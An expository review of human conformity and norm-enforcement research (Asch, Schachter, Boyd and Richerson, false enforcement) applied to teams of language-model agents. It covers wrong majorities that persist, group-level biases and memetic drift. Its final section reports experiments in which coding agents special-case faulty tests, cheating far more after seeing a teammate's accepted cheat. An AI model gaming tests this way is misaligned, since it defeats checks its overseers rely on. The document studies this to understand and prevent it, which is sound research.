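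Researchers have repeatedly applied groupthink to the Challenger launch. Esser and Lindoerfer (1989), in *Groupthink and the space shuttle challenger accident*, coded 88 statements in the Rogers Commission's report as evidence for or against each element of the theory. Twice as many supported groupthink as contradicted it. The ratio rose during the last 24 hours before launch and then stayed high. But analyses of the same report have disagreed about which symptoms of groupthink were present. According to Esser, a 1991 analysis by Moorhead and colleagues found all eight, while Esser's own 1995 analysis found only five, which did not include the illusion of invulnerability.

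The count of statements in the Commission's report also depends on which witnesses the Commission called and how it presented the evidence. Vaughan (2004) points out in *Theorizing disaster* that fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference on the eve of the launch, and the Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching. She adds that the Commission took Leon Ray's early protest about the joint out of context, because Ray later served on a team that corrected the problems he had identified.

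Groupthink explains little in Vaughan's account. Janis described amiable groups whose members go easy on one another's ideas, but Vaughan calls the teleconference "heated and adversarial". NASA's rules required managers to attack engineering arguments this way. The 34 participants were spread across three sites and were not a close-knit group. Their belief that O-ring damage was acceptable came from years of formal reviews, not from the mood of one meeting.

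*Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) also explains the silence at the end of the call differently. During Thiokol's private break, people at the other two sites expected a cancellation, and the senior Marshall manager was already listing whom to phone to stop the launch. Thiokol's engineers could not hear this and did not know they had support. When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching, the other sites did not know that its engineers still objected. Others with useful opinions said nothing because of their rank and the rules about who could speak. A muted telephone line and a hierarchy were enough to produce what Janis called an illusion of unanimity.

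When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he said. His complaint also applies to groupthink, since both theories attribute what happened to the group rather than to individual choices. The remedies differ, though. An impartial leader and some outsiders might have helped if the trouble was the mood of a loyal group, but the same people would have needed different rules if it was the standard of proof and the chain of command.

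### Conformity and the single ally

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s had almost none of the conditions Janis considered important, including a leader, a crisis and a history of working together. Asch seated a student among several people who were secretly working for him, and asked each person to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On twelve of the eighteen rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch reported that 123 students facing a unanimous majority gave the wrong answer on 36.8% of these rounds, while people judging such lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the students never gave in, and some went along almost every time.

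Students erred on 3.6% of the rounds with one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three. Having more than three opponents made little difference. Unanimity mattered far more than the size of the majority. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, students went along with the majority only a quarter as often. Their errors also fell, to 9%, when the dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's choice.

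Asch also had the ally change sides. For six rounds the ally answered correctly, and most students stayed independent. Then he joined the majority, and the students began to err about as often as those who had never had an ally. When he instead left the room on a pretext, the students' errors rose much less. This suggests that a holdout who gives in weakens the remaining holdouts more than one who leaves. A correction mechanism that converts or excludes a group's first holdout therefore makes the second easier to sway.

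Some of Asch's students told him they had thought the majority must be right, while others said they had not wanted to stand out. Deutsch and Gerard (1955) named these effects informational and normative influence, and separated them by letting some people answer anonymously from behind partitions. Those people conformed less than people who answered face to face, but they still made more errors than people who answered alone. Some of the effect therefore remains when nobody can identify the dissenter, because people treat others' answers as evidence. That is often sensible, since several independent observers are usually more reliable than one, but it misleads people when the others have copied one another or, as in Asch's laboratory, agreed on their answers in advance.

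Asch's conformity finding has been replicated, although the size of the effect varies. Bond and Smith (1996) combined 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's line-judging task. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and was higher in more collectivist countries. Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Switzerland and measured an error rate of 33%, close to the original. Paying people for correct answers reduced it to 25%. When the researchers replaced the lines with political statements, 38% of the answers followed the group.

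The majorities in Asch's experiments did not argue with the student or do anything to him. The experiments show why a member might abandon a standard, but not how a group treats a member who keeps it.

### From argument to rejection

Stanley Schachter studied this question in *Deviation, Rejection, and Communication* (1951). He set up 32 student clubs and had each discuss the case of Johnny Rocco, a young delinquent awaiting sentence. Members chose how Rocco should be treated on a seven-point scale from only love to only discipline, and most chose a point towards the lenient end. Three people in each club worked for Schachter. One, the "deviate", insisted on the harshest position throughout. Another, the "slider", started with that position and let the group persuade him to change it. The third agreed with the majority from the start.

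Members first tried to persuade the deviate, speaking to him far more than to the other two, and in most clubs they kept doing so until the end. In clubs whose members liked the group and considered the topic its proper business, talk directed at him rose and then fell. The fall came mainly from the members who later rejected him most strongly, as if they had given up on him.

Afterwards Schachter told the members that the club might have to shrink and asked them to rank one another by whom they would most like to keep. They ranked the deviate last. When they filled the club's committees, they tended to keep him off the important one and put him on the dullest. They treated the slider much like the person who had agreed all along. The groups evidently judged members by their final position and did not hold earlier disagreement against them. A holdout can therefore usually restore his standing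 by giving in, which gives him a continuing reason to do so.

The evidence for this study's findings is weaker than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Deviation, rejection, and communication*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Wesselmann and colleagues in 2014, with mixed results. Groups again voted against the deviate, but the effect was smaller. The committee result did not replicate, and the pattern of conversation only tended in the original direction.

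Schachter's deviate also differs from a holdout in that the group never held his position. A member who defends a standard that everyone once accepted can appeal to the others' memory of it or to a written rule, and might get a better hearing. But the others may resent the reminder. Neither Schachter's study nor the replication can show which effect is stronger.

### Why punishment can hold almost any rule in place

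*Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) argues that members do better by following a rule if enough of the group punishes whoever breaks it and being punished is worse than following it. This holds whether the rule is useful, pointless or harmful to everybody.

Consider a crew of twenty aircraft mechanics whose original rule is to report every crack. Some of them have started to report only the long ones, and they make life difficult for anyone who holds up work by reporting the rest. One mechanic still reports everything. Let *g* be what this mechanic gains from keeping the old rule before anyone reacts, including the value of a clear conscience. Let *s* be the cost that each critic can impose, *m* the number of colleagues who penalise reporting every crack, and *o* the number who still penalise leaving cracks out.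 Keeping the old rule pays only as long as

*g* > *s*(*m* − *o*).

Suppose *g* is 6 and *s* is 1. If 12 colleagues enforce the new habit and 7 enforce the old rule, the right-hand side is 5, and the mechanic does better by reporting everything. If one colleague then switches to the new habit, the split becomes 13 to 6 and the right-hand side rises to 7. The mechanic no longer does better by keeping the old rule, despite having learned nothing new about cracks. Passenger safety affects the result only if the mechanic personally cares about it, which makes it part of *g*.

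The inequality also shows that punishment cannot start the drift. At first, all nineteen colleagues enforce the old rule, so the first mechanic to skip a crack faces nineteen critics. Something else has to start it, such as a deadline, a faulty test that rewards cheating or a run of flights that return safely. Once enough colleagues enforce the new habit, the penalties that used to protect the original standard fall on the mechanics who keep it.

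Punishing people also takes effort and can provoke retaliation. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that everyone benefits from punishment, so a member who follows the rule but leaves enforcement to others does better than the punishers. If members copy whoever does best, punishers should become rarer. Boyd and Richerson's solution was a strategy that also penalises members who fail to punish, so that standing by becomes as risky as breaking the rule. Henrich and Boyd showed that a weak tendency to copy the majority can also sustain punishment. When nearly everyone follows a rule, there is hardly anyone to punish, so punishers do only slightly worse than bystanders, and the tendency to copy the majority is enough to offset that disadvantage.

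These results concern what can be stable, and real groups often lack the conditions they assume. Members may not see who broke a rule, or may disagree about what the rule is. Competition can also eliminate harmful rules, since a group that keeps one may fail or lose members to another group. But that can take years, and until then a harmful rule can look as secure as a good one.

### Enforcing a rule that one privately rejects

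The enforcers discussed so far may believe in the rule, but Robb Willer, Michael Macy and their colleagues studied people who enforce one they don't believe in. In Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes, fear of ridicule explains why the townspeople pretend to see the clothes. For Macy, the real puzzle is why someone who can't see them would criticise others for admitting that they can't either.

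Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, built a computer model of a population in which a few fanatics support a norm and the great majority privately oppose it. Each simulated person watches their neighbours, then decides whether to comply with the norm and whether to enforce it. Opponents comply when the pressure from enforcers around them exceeds the strength of their conviction. They need somewhat more pressure before they also enforce the norm, because enforcing it is an added burden.

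The outcome depends on how many people each person can see. For example, doubters might comply once more than 20% of the people they see are enforcing the norm, and enforce it themselves above 22%. In a town where everybody watches 1,000 others, of whom ten are fanatics, a doubter sees 1% enforcing and ignores them. If people watch only their eight nearest neighbours, a doubter who lives beside two fanatics sees 25% enforcing, so the doubter complies and starts enforcing too. The doubter's other neighbours now see one more enforcer, so some of them may also comply.

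In the simulations, a highly unpopular norm never took over a fully connected network, but where people saw only their neighbours, it could emerge in one place and spread without any authority imposing it. Extra ties between distant parts of the network made this less likely, because a doubter with contacts elsewhere could see how few people were enforcing the norm.

A team of AI agents that all read one shared record resembles the fully connected town, so it has some protection against a few zealous enforcers, but not against a successful cheat, because every agent sees the cheat in the record. Dividing the team into small crews would slow the spread of the cheat but give local enforcers more influence.

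The model assumes that doubters under pressure will enforce the norm. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) tested whether people do this and why. In one experiment, participants tasted three samples of wine from the same bottle, one of them laced with vinegar. Other tasters working for the researchers praised the vinegary sample as the best. According to The Christian Post's *Going Along With Popular Opinion*, half of the participants joined in the praise. Another planted taster then gave an honest opinion, and the participants judged everyone's skill at tasting. Those who had gone along with the group marked down the honest taster in public. A second experiment, in which people evaluated a piece of academic writing, showed the same pattern.

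Willer and colleagues explain this as a way of appearing sincere. People who have given in to pressure worry that others will see through them, and criticising a dissenter makes their own agreement look genuine. A third study confirmed that observers take enforcement as a sign of real belief. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan put the argument this way in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*: an enforcer seems more sincere than a bystander, even though the enforcer is more likely to have broken the norm in private. A norm can then survive as long as enough members of the group worry about seeming insincere.

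If this is right, complaints against a holdout are poor evidence of what the group believes. The loudest critics may privately share the holdout's opinion, and each complaint makes other doubters more afraid to speak up. However, the experiments were small and brief, and no participant's job or friendships depended on what they said about the wine. The experiments show that people can behave this way, but not how often they do in a workplace.

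### When people punish cooperators

Economists often study punishment with a public goods game. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a version run with 16 groups of participants around the world. Four players each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing one cost the contributor a net 0.6 tokens but earned the four players 1.6 in total. After seeing the contributions, players could spend their own tokens to punish one another, and each token spent reduced the other player's earnings by three.

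Researchers expected players to fine those who contributed little. In Boston, Melbourne, Nottingham, Copenhagen, Chengdu and three German-speaking cities, players rarely fined anyone else, and earnings rose over time. In other places, including Muscat, Athens, Riyadh, Samara, Minsk and Istanbul, players also fined people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Some participant pools punished high contributors as heavily as low ones, and in some this cancelled the benefit that punishment usually brings. By the tenth round, players in Athens and Riyadh were contributing only about a third of their tokens, according to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*. Players in Boston earned more than two and a half times as much as those in Muscat.

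Herrmann and colleagues found more of this "antisocial punishment" in countries with weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law. This is a correlation across 16 participant pools, so it cannot separate the effects of these two factors from those of other differences between cities such as Boston and Muscat. Still, the same game with the same fines helped cooperation in one city and did nothing for it in another, because players differed in what they thought they were entitled to punish.

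Revenge is one likely motive. The players who received the heaviest fines were also the most likely to fine cooperators. They could not see who had fined them, but they could guess that it was someone who had contributed more. If revenge was the motive, they were punishing cooperators for imposing fines, and used high contributions only to guess who had imposed them.

In *The Desire to Expel Unselfish Members From the Group*, Parks and Stone (2010) asked people how much they wanted to keep each of several groupmates, whose behaviour the researchers had scripted. Many wanted to expel a member who gave a lot to the common pool and took little from it. Further studies ruled out the explanation that this member seemed confused or unpredictable. Some participants said the generous member made everyone else look bad. Others said he was breaking the group's rules, which meant they were using the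 group's current behaviour as the standard.

### Which mechanisms need human motives?

Several of these processes could occur among agents that want nothing from one another, but others require agents that care about belonging, reputation or revenge.

| Process | Minimum it needs | Is a human motive essential? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-censorship | A member who wants to stay in favour or avoid disunity | Yes |
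| Mindguarding | Someone who wants to protect the leader or the group's confidence | Yes, but a reporting rule can block the same information |
| Conformity from not wanting to stand out | Discomfort at being the odd one out | Yes |
| Conformity from treating answers as evidence | Access to other members' answers | No |
| Rejection of the deviate | A ranking based on closeness to the group's position | No |
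| Punishment that holds a rule in place | Penalties, and members who adjust to them | No |
| Enforcement of a norm that most reject | Members who enforce when enough neighbours do | No in the computer model, but the wine experiment relies on a wish to seem sincere |
| Punishment of cooperators | Penalties aimed at members who differ, or at suspected punishers | Not for the first kind, but the second is revenge |

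The entries marked "no" require neither malice nor awareness. A program that copies frequent answers, lowers the scores of unusual agents and sends work to high-scoring ones contains both imitation and sanctions. The mechanics' inequality would apply to its agents if they adjusted their behaviour to protect their scores.

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who defer to a boss or keep quiet to preserve the peace, so a model may behave the same way even if it lacks the feelings behind that behaviour. Experiments on the models themselves are needed to show whether they do so when they can vote on, report or fine one another.

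Automatic sanctions can also be harsher than human ones in that they can skip the argument before rejection. Members of Schachter's clubs argued with the deviate before they rejected him, so he could give his reasons and might have persuaded someone. A system that lowers an agent's reliability score whenever it differs from its team rejects the agent without anyone considering its reasons.

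## How can a population of aligned agents settle on a position that none would choose alone?

A group of AI agents can hold a position that each member would reject if asked alone, even when nobody punishes dissent, if the agents give weight to one another's answers. Once most of the answers an agent sees are wrong, it is likely to answer wrongly too, and the next agent then sees that wrong answer among the others. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how strongly language models follow a majority and worked out when a wrong majority lasts.

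### The conformity model

The researchers put 50 copies of one language model in a group and gave each copy one of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step they picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents with their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The prompt contained no instruction to agree with anyone and left out the agent's previous answer. The agents also had no memory, so the list was the only information they had. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political but a few trivial, such as pizza and pasta.

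One formula fitted the agents' choices for almost every model and pair:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

*P*(*m*) is the chance that an agent picks the first opinion. The other symbols have these meanings:

- *m* is the state of the group: the number of agents holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 for an even split, +1 if everyone holds the first opinion and −1 if everyone holds the second. If 80% hold the second, *m* is −0.6.
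- β is conformity strength, or how strongly an agent's choice follows the majority it observes. At β = 0 agents choose at random. When β is high, even a small majority sways nearly all of them.
- *h* is the model's own bias. A positive *h* favours the first opinion and a negative *h* the second.

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1, so the formula turns the majority and the bias into a probability between 0 and 1. Because *m* and *h* are added, a bias of 0.2 has the same effect on an agent as five of the 50 agents switching to the first opinion.

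Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others while an outside field pulls them all one way. De Marzo and colleagues found that the curve kept its shape under five wordings of the prompt and in groups of 20 to 500 agents, although β and *h* shifted somewhat.

### When a wrong majority lasts

Suppose the first opinion is the intended one, β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. An agent that sees an even split then picks the intended opinion 69% of the time. The table shows how often it picks the wrong opinion as the majority holding it grows, both with this bias and with a stronger bias of 0.3.

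| Share of the group that is wrong | Chance that the next agent picks wrongly, *h* = 0.2 | Chance that the next agent picks wrongly, *h* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 72% | 72% | 64% |
| 80% | 83% | 77% |
| 90% | 92% | 88% |
| 94% | 94% | 91% |
| 100% | 96% | 94% |

With *h* = 0.2, a wrong majority shrinks if it starts below about 72% and grows to about 94% if it starts above that. For example, an agent that sees a wrong majority of 60% picks wrongly only half the time, but an agent that sees one of 80% picks wrongly 83% of the time. The group stays at about 94% because agents who see that share pick wrongly equally often, even though every agent has a bias towards the other opinion. With *h* = 0.3, agents always pick wrongly less often than the group they see, so even a unanimous wrong group drifts back.

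The exact boundary between these two cases follows from the formula. A group stays where it is when its agents' choices reproduce the *m* they see. The average choice, counting the first opinion as +1 and the second as −1, is 2*P*(*m*) − 1, so the condition is

*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)].

For β = 2 and *h* = 0.2 this equation has three solutions: the state with 94% on the wrong side, the turning point at 72%, and a state with 99% on the intended side. As *h* increases, the 94% state and the turning point move towards each other. At a critical bias, *h*_c, they meet and disappear. At that value the curve tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] only just touches the straight line *m*, so the two have the same slope, which is 1:

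β(1 − tanh²[β(*m* + *h*)]) = 1.

Since tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] equals *m* at this point, the equation simplifies to β(1 − *m*²) = 1, which gives *m* = −√(1 − 1/β) on the wrong side. Rearranging the condition for a steady group gives *h* = artanh(*m*)/β − *m*, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Putting in the value of *m* yields

*h*_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh√(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so *h*_c is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A wrong majority can therefore last if the bias is 0.2, but not if it is 0.3. If β rises to 3, *h*_c rises to 0.43, and a wrong majority can last even with a bias of 0.3. If β is 1 or less, no wrong majority can last, however weak the bias. The equation ignores chance. In a real group of 50, a run of unlikely choices could eventually end a wrong majority, so "lasting" here means long-lived rather than permanent.

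### Which models get stuck

For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the region where a wrong majority can last. The share was about 60% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Smaller models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had lower β and fewer pairs in that region.

To test the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues picked 20 random pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of the agents on the side that the model's bias opposed. That majority generally persisted where the formula predicted it would and dissolved elsewhere. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on self-identification. When 70% to 80% of the agents started on biological sex classification, some runs ended on each side, and when 90% did, almost every run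 stayed on biological sex classification. With renewable energy and fossil fuels, however, Gemma's groups settled on renewable energy from every starting split.

Larger models mostly had higher β than smaller ones from the same family, and the researchers expect the problem to grow as models improve. That forecast is based on three model families, and the difference was pronounced in only one. All nine models are also well behind the best available in late 2026.

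### Why removing the cause does not restore the norm

In a further experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added "stubborn" agents that never changed their opinion. They put 35 that always backed biological sex classification into a group of 50 Gemma agents. The group switched to that opinion and kept it after the researchers removed all 35. When the topic was renewable energy, the group went back to its old opinion after the stubborn agents left, even when there had been 225 of them.

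The list of opinions explains the difference. By the time the 35 stubborn agents left, the regular agents had filled the list with the new opinion, and each agent that read it was likely to choose that opinion again. In the example with β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, the list is still 94% wrong after the cause of the shift is removed, and the group recovers only if something brings that share below 72%. Physicists call this hysteresis, meaning that a system's state depends on its history as well as present conditions.

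Replacing the agents one by one would not help. These agents had no memory, so each query was in effect already a new agent reading the list. If a company replaced its drifted agents one at a time, each new agent would see a list that is 94% wrong and would pick wrongly 94% of the time. Testing agents separately would not reveal the problem, because an agent questioned without the list can still give the intended answer. Clearing the whole list at once would work better, because the agents would then have no majority to follow.

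A temporary incentive could shift a group in the same way as temporary agents. Suppose a batch of faulty tests rewards special-casing so strongly that it changes *h* from +0.2 to −0.3. An honest majority can't last at that bias, so the team moves to special-casing. When the company repairs the tests, *h* returns to +0.2, but the team keeps special-casing. This is a prediction from the formula, since the experiments studied stated opinions rather than coding habits.

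Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found the same persistence in groups of 30 agents that considered claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. They gradually added agents that never gave up the claim, then withdrew them, and belief stayed at 100%. The least plausible claims needed the most pressure to take hold but then persisted just as firmly. The researchers used two small models and told each agent in its prompt that it tends to accept what enough trusted peers accept. The study therefore supports the account of persistence better than it shows how readily models conform without being told to.

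The timing of a withdrawal also matters. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports simulations in which 80 AI agents argued against the prevailing opinion in a simulated human population. Opinion remained shifted by 1% when the agents were withdrawn after 10 steps, and by 5.5% when they were withdrawn after 30. These shifts are much smaller than the complete reversals in the Gemma groups, but they also persisted after the agents that caused them were gone.

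### Preferences that appear only in groups

The Gemma groups needed a push to settle on the opinion they were biased against. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) found that a group can develop a preference without any push. Its agents played a naming game in randomly chosen pairs. Both agents picked a name from a list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters and did not know it belonged to a larger group. When the names were ten letters, groups of 24 agents still came to agree on one, in most models within 15 rounds.

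All the letters were equally good, but groups settled on some far more often than others. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents with empty memories showed no significant preference, but the groups did. The groups' preference came from how agents reacted to a mixed history. If a Llama 3.1 agent had played M while its partner played Q, then played Q while its partner played M, it chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing a single agent before its first encounter can't detect this imbalance, which appears only once the agent has a history.

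Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, repeated the game with four models and eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning. They recorded how each model responds to every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate groups that would be too expensive to run directly. Interaction changed the preferences of single agents in three ways:

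- **It amplified them.** Llama agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that settled on "Mexican" more often than the lean alone would suggest.
- **It created them.** GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups chose "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000.
- **It reversed them.** Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" on their own, but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

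The reversal is the clearest case of a group choosing what its members would not choose alone, because the researchers did not impose a majority or add stubborn agents. It also shows that a test with five agents can miss an outcome that occurs with six. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what agents prefer alone and what the group chooses, and they make no claim about which word is better.

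### When chance picks the winner

Agents can also reach agreement by luck. Suppose every agent in a group is equally likely to call something "Dog" or "Cat". If one agent happens to say "Cat", the listener becomes slightly more likely to say "Cat" in its next conversation. These chance choices build on one another until every agent says the same word. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, calls this memetic drift, after genetic drift, in which a gene variant can spread through a population without being useful.

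If the agents have a slight bias, the size of the group determines whether bias or luck decides. In Tanaka's model of two competing words, the favoured word wins with a probability of roughly

1 / (1 + exp(−*kNb*/*a*)),

where *N* is the number of agents, *k* is the number of words in each message, *b* is the bias, and *a* is how far a listener moves towards what it hears. Take single-word messages, a bias of 0.01 and an *a* of 0.5. The favoured word then wins 54% of the time in a group of 8, which is little better than a coin toss. It wins 73% of the time in a group of 50 and practically always in a group of 800. Experiments with GPT-4o followed this pattern. The winner varied from run to run with 8 agents, but with 800 it was consistently "Cat". A small pilot can therefore make a system look unbiased when the full deployment will follow the bias every time.

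*Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the model to a choice between municipal budget plans with neutral code names. It covers near-ties, where several options are defensible and nothing outside the group favours any of them. Chance is less likely to overturn a clear rule against special-casing tests. But if the instructions only ask for "good, practical code", a small team could settle on one reading by luck, and its unanimity would be no evidence that it had reached that reading by reasoning.

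### How many committed agents can turn a group?

Once their groups had settled on a name, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% in Llama 3, about one agent in a group of 48, to 67% in Llama 2. In laboratory experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Much of the variation depended on which name the group had settled on. Committed agents struggled to displace a name that groups of that model tended to favour, but easily displaced an unfavoured one. In Llama 3.1, groups abandoned the unfavoured name even without committed agents.

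The conformity model has the same asymmetry. De Marzo and colleagues derive a tipping point by adding stubborn agents to the majority that each regular agent sees. With β = 2 and a bias of *h* = 0.2, their equation implies that about 20 stubborn agents are needed to push 50 regular ones away from the intended opinion, but that three are enough to bring them back. With no bias, it takes about ten in either direction. If three stubborn agents held the intended opinion in the biased case, a correction mechanism that removed them would leave the wrong majority in place. Three are enough here because a bias of 0.2 is close to the critical value of 0.27, and a group with a weaker bias would need more.

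Agents respond to the majority they see, which can differ from the real one. A minority looks larger than it is when its members post more often. If a coding team's record listed only accepted work, every visible solution to a faulty test would special-case that test, no matter how many agents had refused to write such code.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a few committed agents can convert a group, whichever side they are on. Dhayalkar measured how eight small models change their stated confidence in a claim after hearing from one peer, then used the results to simulate populations of 10,000. In these simulations, up to 10% of the agents stayed 95% confident that the claim was true, whether or not it was. They moved the average confidence by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their main effect was to prevent consensus, and for one model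 the share of runs that reached it fell from 91% to 17%.

The outcome depended more on the small change in confidence from each conversation than on what the agents believed at the start. If every round raises the average confidence in a false claim by 0.02, thirty rounds raise it from 0.3 to 0.9. Populations of four of the eight models ended up believing false claims. The agents in this study heard one peer at a time and never saw a majority, which may explain why committed agents had less influence than in the naming game. If holdouts only prevent consensus, a monitor can still detect the disagreement.

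### How far the results apply to working agents

De Marzo and colleagues gave their agents two options, but agents at work usually have more. A coding agent that meets a faulty test can cheat, report the fault, ask for help or leave the test failing, and some of these could serve as a compromise between what the group does and what the rule requires. A formula for two opinions can't show whether drift would stop at such a compromise.

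Contested political opinions are also an uncertain stand-in for alignment. In the formula, *h* measures which way a model leans, and "misaligned" only means that the group has settled on the opposite side. A developer might have no view on mandatory voting but a firm one on cheating, and might train the model much harder against cheating. If the resulting bias were strong enough, a wrong majority could not last, as with renewable energy.

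Models conform less when a question has a correct answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed twelve models the answers of seven peers who had all given the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. The conformity experiments on Gemma, Gemini and GPT-5 mini used no such reasoning or as little as possible, so they probably overstate how readily a reasoning agent would follow the group. Conformity rose to 16.7% when the models shared a group label with the majority and fell to 7.6% when the majority belonged to another group. Adding one peer from the majority's group who answered correctly made no difference, whereas a single ally greatly reduced conformity among Asch's students.

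In the conformity experiments, every agent saw every other agent's opinion. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) arranged agents on a grid where each saw only its four nearest neighbours, and the neighbours had little influence. The agents agreed mainly because they were copies of one model with the same bias, so their agreement was no more informative than asking a single agent many times. The study used three small models, and the agents chose between "yes" and "no" with no subject attached. The result nevertheless suggests that a wrong majority influences agents less when they see only a small part of it. A shared record removes that protection because it lets every agent see all the others' work.

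The researchers also created the large wrong majorities themselves. The formula predicts whether such a majority will last but doesn't explain how one would arise in a working team. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) applied the same equation to more realistic tasks without imposing a majority. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents discussed which shares to buy. When the randomness of their answers was set low, a modest lean towards American companies became a consensus within one or two rounds, and the portfolios earned less. In smaller tests of the theory, mixing different kinds of agents made the shift more gradual. These groups exaggerated a bias they already had, which is easier than reversing one, and their agents gained nothing by breaking a written rule.

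## Does rule-breaking become the norm in teams of AI agents?

Coding agents can settle on behaviour that their instructions forbid, whereas the agents that discussed shares broke no rule when they settled on American companies. In experiments by Vaid, agents running on several models cheated far more often once they saw that a teammate's cheat had passed an automatic check. Warnings from honest agents worked well before the check had accepted a cheat and much less well afterwards.

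### One accepted cheat

Vaid ran 17 experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. They included 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked. Every agent received a programming problem with a wrong answer in one of its tests, so correct code always failed. An agent could avoid cheating by submitting correct code anyway, or by writing "ABORT" and explaining the fault. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model in the first 14 experiments, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

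In teams of 4 or 16, agents could also read a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. When the record held an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it held only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teams produced the records themselves, and a cheat was more likely to appear when the problem tempted everyone on the team. In later experiments, Vaid planted the cheats instead. When the record held one planted cheat, 96% of Luna agents cheated, compared with 44% when it held none. For GPT-4.1 the share rose from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra started at 17% and reached 58%.

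The first cheats needed no example. In the opening round, while the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid found the cause in a single sentence of the instructions, which told agents that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. Figures from three of the experiments with Luna show how much this sentence and the sight of a cheat each contributed:

| | No cheat in the record | A teammate's cheat in the record |
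|---|---|---|
| **No mention of acceptance** | 6% | 64% |
| **Acceptance mentioned** | 44% | 96% |

The experiments differed in other details, so only large differences between their results are informative. Agents cheated much more often after learning what the check would accept, and also after seeing an unlabeled cheat. When they had done both, nearly all of them cheated, even though their instructions always included the rule against special-casing.

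### What the check's approval did

Agents often gave the acceptance as their reason. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". But nobody had judged the approach; a program had only compared the code's answers with a list that contained a mistake. The agents took the result as a sign of what the team allowed. Vaid concludes that the group's norm came from the automatic check.

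Withdrawing the approval helped only partly. In one experiment, 68% of agents still cheated when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, compared with 96% when the acceptance stood. In another, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat with the reviewer's verdict cheated anyway. Adding a note that the test was faulty cut cheating from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for Luna.

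### Warnings before and after acceptance

An honest agent could prevent most of the cheating if it spoke up early. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat and the team chat was silent, 54 of 84 agents cheated. That number fell to 18 when an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

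Once the check had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents given the same kind of warning still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Vaid estimates that the warning divided the odds of cheating by about 25 in the first set of comparisons and by about 7 after an acceptance. But the acceptance had raised the odds so much that most agents cheated despite the warning.

Where the honest agent objected also mattered. Vaid put an "ABORT" note, the form of objection the instructions prescribed, above the honest agent's code in a record that also held an accepted cheat. The note had almost no effect, as 78 of 84 agents cheated with it there and 81 without it. An honest agent that follows its instructions exactly may therefore have little influence on its teammates.

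Seeing honest teammates fail can even push agents towards cheating. On one problem, no agent in a team of seven cheated when the record was empty, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. This is probably because the failures showed that honest code would not pass.

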